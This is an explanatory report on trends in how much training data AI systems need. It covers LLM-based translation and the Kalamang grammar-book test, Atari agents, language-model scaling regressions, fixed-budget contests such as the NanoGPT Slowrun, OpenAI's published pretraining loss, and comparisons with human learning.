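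ALMA, a translation system based on LLaMA-2, was trained in two stages. Because LLaMA-2 had learned mostly from English, the first stage used up to 20 billion tokens of monolingual text in six languages, including English. The second used 58,000 sentence pairs by human translators, taken from old WMT tests and a similar collection. Together, the two stages raised LLaMA-2's average score across ten translation directions by more than 12 BLEU. ALMA outscored NLLB, Meta's specialised translation network with 54 billion parameters, and roughly matched it when the first stage used only a billion tokens.

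BigTranslate, a similar system based on the first LLaMA, was trained on over 300 million pairs, about 5,000 times as many as ALMA. It gained at most 3 or 4 BLEU over its base model, although it covered far more languages. The survey *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025) cites a comparison of 15 public language models in which fine-tuning beat both few-shot prompting and training from scratch.

The figure of 58,000 excludes about 8,000 pairs that Xu and colleagues used for validation, as well as any accidental pairs in LLaMA-2's pretraining text. There were probably many accidental pairs, because Briakou and colleagues found translations in web pages, books and other kinds of text that most language models train on. The 58,000 pairs may mainly teach the model to translate using what it learned in pretraining.

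### The leading systems of 2025 and 2026

Most of the 36 systems entered in the main WMT competition in 2025 used large language models, usually after fine-tuning. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) also evaluated 24 other systems, including general-purpose models and online translation services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, did best overall and led in 14 language pairs.

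No one has published a count of the sentence pairs in Gemini's training data. Even Google might have to search the data for them, as Briakou and colleagues did with PaLM. Gemini, the best system of 2025, therefore can't be placed on a trend in the number of sentence pairs used.

The same is true of many entries from 2026. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for 23 translation directions that relies on extra computation when translating. A language model writes a series of translations, each meant to improve on the earlier ones. Language models then compare the candidates two at a time and vote for the best. Neither step requires training on sentence pairs, but the underlying models may have trained on any number of them.

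The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists several entries in which multiple AI agents work on a translation, and a system for Northern Sami and English that its developer made by combining dictionaries and translating rules.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Sentence pairs are easier to count for a language that hardly appears on the internet, such as Kalamang, which is spoken in Indonesia. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang for a test called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). A language model receives a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 375 sentence pairs in its prompt, and then translates between Kalamang and English. Surveys of experts on when AI will reach various milestones include a similar task, translating a newly found language.

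For comparison, a person studied the same materials, took the test and did better than the language models of the time. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) criticises this comparison because each direction had only 50 test sentences, all short and easy, and the person could have learned from them while taking the test. When Google later tested its Gemini models, the same person, who wasn't fluent in Kalamang, rated both their own translations and the models'.

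Aycock and colleagues also questioned whether the models learned from the grammar at all. The book contains more than 1,200 example sentences with translations, so they separated these and the translated words from the explanations. They gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. The scores are in chrF++, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short runs of letters and words.

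| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences, word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

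When translating into English, the book's example sentences alone worked as well as the whole book, which is over five times as long. When translating into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers formatted the examples more clearly and included the book's word-by-word analysis of each one. The share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the prompt predicted the score, and the book's explanations added no significant benefit beyond the extra words in them.

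A much smaller specialised network did about as well when trained on the same sentences. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB on the book's examples. The fine-tuning took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang and 28.6 translating into English. Adding 400 sentence pairs raised the scores to 38.7 and 36.9.

The Kalamang results therefore mainly show how well a model pretrained on other languages can learn from about 1,600 sentence pairs and a dictionary. That is still very few pairs, about a third as many as in Sennrich and Zhang's smallest corpus. The explanations did help Gemini somewhat. It scored over 10 points higher with them than with no material, but the explanations also contain Kalamang words.

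Aycock and colleagues tested two language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Both are far weaker than today's models, so the results don't rule out that a current model could work through the grammatical rules and apply them. Gemini already made some use of grammar in a related test, where it was better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when the prompt contained a summary of the language's main features along with the examples.

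*Cartridges* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026) still use the Kalamang test to study better ways for models to absorb long texts. *SIEVE* prints no examples from the test, to keep them out of future training data. But the grammar itself came out in 2022, so newer models may already have trained on it.

*Rashid* (2026) points out that researchers lack experts and good test material for the languages that models don't know. It therefore uses ciphers to turn well-documented languages into ones that no model has encountered. Researchers could draw a learning curve for a new language this way, because they can produce as many sentence pairs as they need.

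### Why WMT moved away from BLEU

BLEU scores often don't match human judgement. Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of 20 automatic scores in which BLEU ranked 19th for agreement with human ratings and COMET ranked second. In their own experiment with Russian, BLEU rose and COMET fell as they added sentence pairs. They suspect the model was learning the wording typical of WMT texts, which raises BLEU.

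Scores such as COMET have a different weakness, because a system can choose translations that score well on them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic score to pick one. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair, but people judged it considerably worse than the best systems.

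Another problem for BLEU is that the reference translations are no longer reliably better than the systems' output. In 2025, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. A system that translates better than the reference can lose BLEU points for every improvement. WMT (2026) planned to provide references for only some of that year's language pairs, using machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and checked. The organisers had people evaluate one set of these references as if it were a competing system, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

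Reference translations can still be useful for automatic evaluation. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models ranked whole systems well, but older scores that use references worked better for individual passages.

People now determine the official results by marking the errors in each translation. In its task description, WMT (2026) promised human evaluation of every entry except obviously bad ones, without first using automatic scores to drop weaker systems. The annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems.

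This improves the rankings but interrupts the series of comparable scores needed to track data efficiency. A ranking doesn't show how many sentence pairs a system needs to reach a fixed level, and human scores from different years aren't comparable because the tests change. In 2025, the organisers picked harder texts using a network that predicts translation difficulty, so a system could improve and still score lower than the year before.

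Extending a series at 20.6 or 39.92 BLEU requires running new systems on the 2014 tests. Those sentences and their translations have been online for over a decade, so current language models have probably trained on them. The scoring software would also have to stay the same, because switching software alone changed Artetxe and colleagues' English-to-French result by 2.6 points.

Using an old system as the threshold, instead of an old score, would be more reliable. Each year, researchers could have the old system and newer ones translate new texts, then ask annotators to compare the translations without knowing which system produced each. Learning curves for the newer systems would then show how many sentence pairs they need to match the old one. For systems based on language models, researchers would also have to search the pretraining text for accidental sentence pairs, which outsiders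 can't do unless the developer releases that text.

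## Trends measured in Atari games and language modelling

Papers on game-playing systems usually plot the score against the amount of play, so the trend in data efficiency is easier to follow in games than in image recognition or translation. Language models have no comparable set of curves, but several groups have recently held the amount of training text fixed and tried to train models that learn as much from it as possible.

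### Atari games

A game-playing agent receives images of the screen, called frames, chooses a joystick movement and learns from changes in its score. The standard test uses 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. In 2015, DeepMind's agent DQN learned to play most of them from 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. Researchers convert the score in each game to a scale on which random play is 0 percent and a human tester's score is 100 percent, and take the median over all the games.

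*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* uses DQN's median score as its first threshold and counts the frames each later agent played before first reaching it. Agents often train on stored frames repeatedly, but each frame counts only once, so the total measures distinct examples.

Dorner took the figures from training curves in published papers rather than retraining any agents, and interpolated some values where a plot was too coarse to read exactly. An Atari agent keeps receiving new frames, so the curve from a single training run can serve as a rough learning curve. This method would not work for ImageNet, where a network trains on the same images repeatedly and the training curve shows only how many passes it needs.

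Dorner noted the fewest frames any agent had needed by each paper's publication date, then fitted an exponential curve to these records. A paper that set no record still added a point, so long periods without progress lengthened the estimated halving time.

The number of frames needed to match DQN's score on Atari games halved every 11 months. For the scores of three later agents, the halving time was 10 months (DDQN), 15 months (Dueling DQN) and 18 months (C51). All four halving times are shorter than the 21 months estimated for ImageNet from AlexNet and a well-tuned ResNet-200.

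A few record-setting agents determine these trends. At C51's score, the record changed only once in three years, so one misread curve could alter the result considerably. Progress was also uneven, with hardly any in 2016 and rapid gains in 2017 from a new family of methods that predict the whole range of possible future scores instead of the average. The last record in the collection dates from 2018, although the search extended into 2020.

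DQN may look less efficient than it was. Published curves rarely reach the best score reported for the same agent, and the gap is unusually large for DQN. AlexNet's 90 passes create a similar problem, since an inefficient baseline makes all the later savings look larger.

Tuning matters as much for Atari agents as it does for small image and translation datasets. Researchers changed the settings of Rainbow, an agent from 2017, partly by making it train more often on stored frames. The changes cut the frames it needed by a factor of more than 10 when play was severely limited. One version used 32 times as much computation per frame. Dorner therefore interprets some of the progress in 2019 as a sign of new interest in learning from little play rather than of better ideas. But more computation doesn't explain the whole trend, because the successive versions of DQN that dominate the comparison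 all used networks of the same size.

Atari agents can also save data in a way that image classifiers can't, because their actions determine which frames they see. Better exploration accounts for some of the records. Dorner expects slower progress when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded games, which is closer to training on ImageNet.

The trend seems to have continued after 2020. EfficientZero, a 2021 agent that plans with a learned model of each game, came close to DQN's performance with 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play. That is 500 times fewer than DQN used, which works out to a halving every nine months since 2015. This two-hour test covers only 26 of the 57 games, so the figure is not quite comparable with the earlier ones.

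Meanwhile, the largest number of frames any project used per game grew 450-fold in about five years, to 90 billion, or 48 years of play. The best median score doubled every 12 months when agents had no limit on play, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million frames. Dorner concludes that about half of the progress in scores came from more play and the rest from better methods and more computation.

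Data requirements can't keep halving at these rates for long. In one simulated walking task, the number of frames needed halved every five months. If that trend continued, within six and a half years an agent would need only a single frame to learn to walk.

### Separate trends for model size and data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach of the ImageNet regression to text. They collected the results of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test sets and fitted a scaling law with separate yearly terms for model size and data:

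loss = (A/N^α)·e^(−r·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−s·t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training set, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Better methods reduce the first term at the rate r, as if the model had become larger, and the second at the rate s, as if there were more text. The halving time for data is then

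T_data = (β/s)·ln 2

and the one for parameters is (α/r)·ln 2. One pass of training takes about 6·N·D operations, so the two kinds of saving combine into a saving in computation:

1/T_compute = 1/T_parameters + 1/T_data

The preferred version of the formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months for computation, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Across all the versions tested, the median was 7.5 months and the range was much wider.

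Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the gains between pairs of models. The table gives the percentage shares for five of the twelve pairs. Gopher is a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters.

| Models compared | More parameters | More data | Methods that save data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 50.2 | 26.0 | 24.4 |
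| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 82.6 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8 | 38.2 | 5.0 |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 61.9 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

Methods that save parameters are missing from the table because their share was almost always zero, so nearly all the measured progress in methods is in the data term. Taken literally, this means that r is about zero, that T_data equals T_compute, and that the text needed for a fixed loss halved roughly every six months. The ImageNet regression, by contrast, attributed most of the progress to methods that save computation.

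The published scores can't really support such a precise division. Ho and colleagues ranked the versions of their formula by how well they predicted the results of models left out of the fit. A version in which methods improved only the use of parameters ranked just behind the preferred one, and a version in which they improved only the use of data ranked three places lower. Developers also tended to introduce better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the regression overstates progress ninefold, as Whitfill's comparison of data exponents suggested it might, the halving time would be more than four years instead of six months.

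Even a reliable value for s would not show how much better models have become at learning from text. Ho and colleagues point out that their formula can't separate improvements in how models use data from improvements in the data itself. A model trained on carefully filtered web pages needs fewer tokens than one trained on raw pages, and in the regression this difference appears as an effect of the year.

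Patel and Han (2026) separate these two effects in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, though for computation rather than the amount of training data. They took a publicly known training recipe (the network design, optimiser and other settings) and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing their loss on any one text would have favoured models trained on the collection most similar to it.

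With a budget of 10 quintillion operations, six years of better data cut computation by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent. If the saving from better recipes were split equally between smaller models and less text, the new recipes would need about half as much text as the old ones (√3.7 ≈ 1.9). That implies a halving time of more than six years for data of constant quality. The equal split is an assumption, and the models were tiny by current standards. Patel and Han think that better data may matter less for large models, and that new designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible.

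### Training on a fixed amount of text

The simplest way to rule out gains from better or more data is to train every model on the same text. A team at Stanford University did this in 2025 with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. Language models normally train on most of their text only once, so the obvious first step is to make more passes over it. After enough passes, though, a model starts to overfit, and larger models overfit more easily.

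Regularisation, the general name for measures against overfitting, delays that point. With strong regularisation, the loss in the Stanford experiments kept falling as the models grew:

loss = L∞ + A/N^α

L∞ is the loss an infinitely large model would reach on the same 200 million tokens. The team estimated it by extending the fitted curve. The estimated limit was clearly lower for an ensemble of independently trained models than for a single model.

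With all of these techniques together, the team estimated a limiting loss that their baseline would have needed 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to reach. No actual model reached this limit, but some of the gain was available at a practical size. When the team distilled an ensemble into a single model an eighth of its size, the small model kept 83 percent of the benefit of ensembling. Their learning curves also predict that the multiplier holds for larger amounts of text, which would match the pattern f(a·d).

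The NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest that began in 2026, is a benchmark for learning from limited data. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text for as long as they like, and the lowest loss on separate validation text wins. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency on 19 March 2026, within a few weeks of the start. Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the 100 million tokens, matched what a standard model would achieve with one billion tokens.

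That gain took an enormous amount of computation. For a fixed text, the cost is roughly

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes × number of models

A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model trained on a billion tokens would have 50 million parameters. The ensemble has 18 billion parameters. One pass through the 100 million tokens would take the ensemble 36 times as much computation as training the smaller model on the full billion, and each further pass would add the same amount. In the VIPriors competition, by comparison, using 20 networks and 30 versions of each test image helped only about as much as doubling the data.

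Entrants to a new benchmark can quickly gain from existing techniques, much as Sennrich and Zhang did when they tuned translation systems for small corpora. A tenfold gain in a few weeks therefore does not show that methods improve at that pace. In an online discussion of *NanoGPT Slowrun*, one of its developers confirmed that strong regularisation and ensembling came partly from the Stanford paper. A commenter also questioned the starting point, a training program that others had optimised for speed rather than data efficiency. The developer replied that it was still much more data-efficient than the plain version of the same program.

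Since 2023, the annual BabyLM challenge has fixed the training data at 100 million words in one version and 10 million in another. It tests models on grammar, language understanding and text prediction. If a model trained on 10 million words matched an earlier winner trained on 100 million, the multiplier would be at least ten for those tests. The Slowrun differs mainly in its emphasis on using more computation to reduce the data needed.

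Filtering also becomes less attractive when the amount of text is fixed. Patel and Han note that developers who filter heavily have to train on the remaining text dozens of times, and that a larger collection of lower average quality can then give better results.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The leading companies rarely publish how well their models predict text before later stages of training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made an exception in November 2026 by releasing the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki regards progress in predicting text as the key to understanding advances in AI and wants companies to use the measure in shared safety standards.

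The record gives the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the sample, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

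GPT-3.5 had a value of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a much later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

Most of the improvement is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then fell steeply. In work for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend (Techkoll,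 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Hestness and colleagues measured exponents of 0.066 and 0.070 for next-word prediction. With those exponents, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 13 to 15 times as much text if nothing else changed. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the exponents come from much smaller models and a different kind of text. More importantly, the improvement could come from training on more text, using larger models, including more or better code in the text, or learning more from each token. Only the last is a gain in data efficiency in the sense of learning more from the same data.

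The record can't separate them because the chart plots loss only against date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Measuring data efficiency would also require the number of distinct tokens each model trained on and some way to account for their quality. The sevenfold acceleration compares two slopes on the same chart, so it isn't a data multiplier either.

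At least part of the jump may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and catch up on computation in several steps. The commenter does not claim to know this. If it is true, the slope since February 2026 mostly shows when OpenAI used its improvements, and the flat stretch before it doesn't show that research on data efficiency had stopped.

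Mowshowitz mentions two weaknesses in the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores, and the sample of code is small. But a small sample matters less when all the models predict the same text, and the recent drop is large.

Other evidence of an acceleration is weaker. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and the two companies used different test texts. Techkoll reports that two indexes of general capability show no break in the trend at the time of OpenAI's jump. Part of the reason may be that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Kaplan writes that this stage greatly improved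 Anthropic's models but hardly changed the loss.

### Fixed budgets and dated records

The Slowrun and the Atari tests with limited play both fix the number of distinct examples and date every result, a combination that the ImageNet and WMT records lack. If a later entry does better, its developers can't have done it by collecting more data, though they may have used more computation.

ImageNet's training set has always been fixed, but it is so large that researchers seldom needed to use fewer images, and the leading systems now add outside data. OpenAI's efficiency tracker recorded dates but ranked entries by computation rather than data. The VIPriors competition came closest to tracking how much data systems need, but it ran for only three years. WMT changes its training material and test sentences from year to year.

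To get a multiplier from a contest with a fixed data budget, someone has to measure the baseline's learning curve beyond that budget. The Slowrun's tenfold figure, for example, depends on knowing how well a standard model does with a billion tokens. Measuring the curve would be easy for images. The organisers of a contest with 50 images per category could train one tuned ResNet-50 on 50, 100, 200 and more images per category, up to the full set of 1.28 million images, and look up how many it needs to match each new record. They would have to publish the computation behind every entry, or a trend in the records might show only that entrants had used more of it. They would also need a second set of test images that nobody sees until the end, since entrants who try hundreds of ideas on the same validation set will pick some that work only on that set.

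## What a trend would say about general intelligence

Some researchers regard efficient learning as the core of intelligence, so for them a trend in data efficiency matters beyond the cost of collecting examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed a definition of this kind, which *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) summarises as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at any particular task. With enough training data or hand-written rules, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill, so a high score alone shows little about its ability to learn.

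In simplified form, Chollet's formula for one task is

(value of the skill × difficulty of generalising to it) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a wide range of tasks. A trend on ImageNet would cover only part of this. A count of training images measures experience but leaves out prior knowledge, such as the researchers' own knowledge that a mirrored cat is still a cat. ImageNet is also just one task.

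Albert Gu, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that models need so much data because they are bad at forming abstractions and filtering out noise. Developers compensate by preparing the data carefully, he writes in *More learning, less data*. On this view, a model that could learn from less data should also reason better and be more robust, so progress in data efficiency would indicate broader progress in AI. Gu admits that it's unclear which of these improvements would cause the others. But many of the data savings on ImageNet and WMT came from tuning or ensembles, which probably don't improve abstraction much.

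### How much video a person needs

People are the usual standard for efficient learning. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) estimated how much video a network would need to train on to recognise objects as well as a person does. The networks were pretrained on 1,301 hours of video, about half from head-mounted cameras and the rest from films, and then trained on 13 labelled images from each ImageNet category.

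In an earlier experiment, two people who had practised with the same number of images reached top-5 accuracies of 88 and 95 percent, and Orhan took 90 percent as human level. The networks reached about 43 percent. A straight line through their accuracies, plotted against the logarithm of the hours watched, reached 90 percent at about a million years of video for one training method and a billion years for the other.

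Two years later, the estimate was 2.3 years. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, used almost four times as much video and varied the size of the network and the resolution of the images as well. The results of 78 networks went into the formula

accuracy = (a₁·log n + b₁) × (a₂·log d + b₂) × (a₃·log r + b₃)

where n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels per image. The table gives top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

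| Hours of video | Parameters | Image width in pixels | With 1% of labels | With 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (measured) | 0.6 billion | 476 | 59.8 | 71.4 |
| 10,000 (projected) | 1.3 billion | 672 | 71.8 | 83.1 |
| 20,000 (projected) | 2.5 billion | 952 | 83.5 | 93.6 |

The 20,000 hours equal 2.3 years of continuous watching, or about three and a half years with time for sleep. When Orhan increased only the amount of video, keeping the network small and the resolution low, the estimate was still between 1 million and 100 million years. Most of the apparent inefficiency in the first study therefore came from holding network size and resolution fixed.

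Neither figure is reliable. The formula has no ceiling, and one more doubling of all three quantities would take its prediction past 100 percent. With 1 percent of the labels, as in the human experiment, even the largest projection falls short of 90 percent. Orhan also reports projections with a more generous 2 percent because people have usually seen many of the objects before. The human standard is uncertain too. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people scored a median of 81 percent, about the same as AlexNet. The middle projection exceeds that score with 2 percent of the labels.

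A cleaner experiment would train a network on everything one child sees, but no such recording exists. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes BabyView, the largest collection of video from children's head-mounted cameras, which has 863 hours from 31 children. One toddler is awake for that many hours in about ten weeks. A version of CLIP trained on 61 hours from a single child learned to connect some words with what they refer to.

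### The case that training has barely improved

The gap looks far wider for language. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million words by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens for every word a person hears or reads by adulthood.

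In the June 2026 essay that makes this comparison, Dwarkesh argues that more and better data has driven recent progress, and that models learn little more from each example than they used to. He describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. The model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times, a checker picks out the successful attempts, and the model trains on them. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies first pay experts to write examples in every field they want to cover. He mentions a job listing for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. The companies that supply such data earn billions of dollars a year.

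He also cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can train on a model's answers, but they can't extract its training methods the same way. He reasons that catching up would be harder if better methods were driving progress. This is fairly weak evidence, because researchers publish many of their methods, and training on a model's answers also transfers the gains from better methods.

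Patel and Han's experiments with old and new training recipes are better evidence, and they support the claim that data mattered more, though the newer recipes clearly helped. The large data savings in contests with a fixed amount of text also suggest that developers had rarely tried to use less data, because more text was available and cheaper than the extra computation.

### How much larger models could save

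Dwarkesh puts the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters, while the human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Larger models learn more from each example, but he calculates that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less text, so growth alone might not close the gap.

The calculation uses a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model that came with it:

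loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that no model can avoid. The fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so making the model 1 percent larger costs as much as adding 1 percent more text. With the best split of a fixed budget, both changes reduce the loss equally:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

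The model-size term is then β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. For an infinitely large model it disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its former value before the total loss gets worse. The amount of text can therefore shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

which confirms the rough figure of ten. A model 20 times larger, matching the brain's count of synapses, would need about 4.5 times less text. A 2024 correction of the Chinchilla fit has exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the limit to about 7.

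The result assumes that the original model had the best balance between model size and amount of training text. Companies often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has a tenth of the ideal number of parameters for its amount of text, the same formula gives a possible reduction in training text of about 40-fold.

The exponents matter even more. Dwarkesh writes that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, but if both exponents were 0.1, the limit would be 2^10, or about 1,000. The formula also describes one family of models trained on most of their text only once, so it doesn't cover repeated passes, ensembles and other ways to use more computation.

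With the published exponents, though, size alone accounts for far less than a factor of 50,000. If words are the right thing to count, people must learn from them differently or have much more to draw on besides the words.

### Prior knowledge

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues that most of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and AI models comes from unfair comparisons. A child learns words while also seeing, hearing and touching the things they describe. The essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second, or 2.4 quadrillion bits by the age of 12. That is 15 times the information a model gets from 40 trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits per token.

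But blind people lack nearly all of this input and are just as intelligent, as both Dwarkesh and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, point out. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the images that leading models train on. The number of bits reaching the eye is also a poor measure of useful experience, because one moment usually looks much like the next. Vision may help a child learn what words mean, but the volume of visual input can't explain why people need so few words to learn from.

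People also rely heavily on what they already know when they learn something new. The essay describes a 2018 experiment with a simple platform game that players normally finished in under two minutes. When researchers disguised the game's objects, including the ladders, players took more than 20 minutes.

Evolution gave humans some prior knowledge, but it can't have given them the equivalent of a trained model, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Dwarkesh thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning, and that the equivalent of training the parameters happens almost entirely during a person's life.

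### Total and marginal efficiency

A model fresh from pretraining resembles an educated adult more than a newborn. This suggests separating total efficiency, which counts all the data a system needs from the start, from marginal efficiency, which counts only the extra examples a trained system needs for a new task. GPT-3 had very low total efficiency, but it could pick up many new text tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Current models can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing it once, or an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation.

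Dwarkesh objects that pretrained models are also inefficient at learning each additional skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts to teach such a model a single skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

Both observations can be right, because they concern different kinds of learning. A model can learn quickly from its prompt, but it loses what it has learned when the session ends unless someone saves it. Lasting changes to its parameters usually take many more examples. People can learn quickly and retain what they learn from the same few examples. Companies may also want a model to perform a skill reliably for millions of customers, which takes more training than basic competence.

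A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but also has years of general experience. Byrnes replies that a fair comparison would give an algorithm 18 years of varied experience too, and that no existing algorithm could absorb it and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author thinks such a learner needs a few more algorithmic ideas, and gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of today's best game-playing agents could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. Two years of continuous driving would still be almost 600 times the teenager's 30 hours.

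### Whether AI needs human-level efficiency

Training can be worthwhile for companies even if it uses data very inefficiently, because one trained model serves everybody. Dwarkesh notes that they can spread the cost over billions of sessions, whereas a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. For example, 40 trillion training tokens spread over 4 billion sessions is 10,000 tokens per session.

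Models trained on vastly more text than any mathematician could read have also done original work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but did badly at simple puzzle games it had never seen. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Human-level total efficiency is evidently not necessary for major discoveries, at least in a field with plenty of written material and a reliable way to check answers.

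Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the necessary records don't exist. The internet is full of advice on negotiating or running a company, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing either. Programming is unusual because the text is the work itself. Improvements in data efficiency don't help with jobs for which there is no relevant data.

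Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Whether a product succeeds depends on what customers turn out to want, and that information doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. Reed therefore expects superintelligence in most fields to come only after companies deploy AI widely and learn from the results.

This is a good argument against expecting a data-efficient system to master every job while still inside a data centre. But data efficiency would matter more once the system began work. A learner that needed ten attempts at a negotiation instead of ten thousand could become useful in a new field before its mistakes became unacceptable. Reed answers that researchers can't develop such a learner without testing it on a wide range of real problems. But games and simulations provide some variety, and it is an open question how far learning ability carries over from them to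 business or politics.

### Milestones in expert surveys

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about data efficiency directly. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists the tasks from one survey, and several of them limit how much the system may learn from:

- Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of human experts, using a single document that exists in both languages.
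- Recognise a new kind of object, such as a platypus, in a wide variety of settings after seeing one labelled image.
- Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself, compared with 50,000 for the champion Lee Sedol.
- Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play.

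The forecasts appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For recognising an object from one image, 32 researchers gave a median of 9.4 years until AI had an even chance of succeeding, or around the end of 2025. For the newly discovered language, the median was 16.6 years, or about 2033. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a median of ten more years for the single image, but from only three people.

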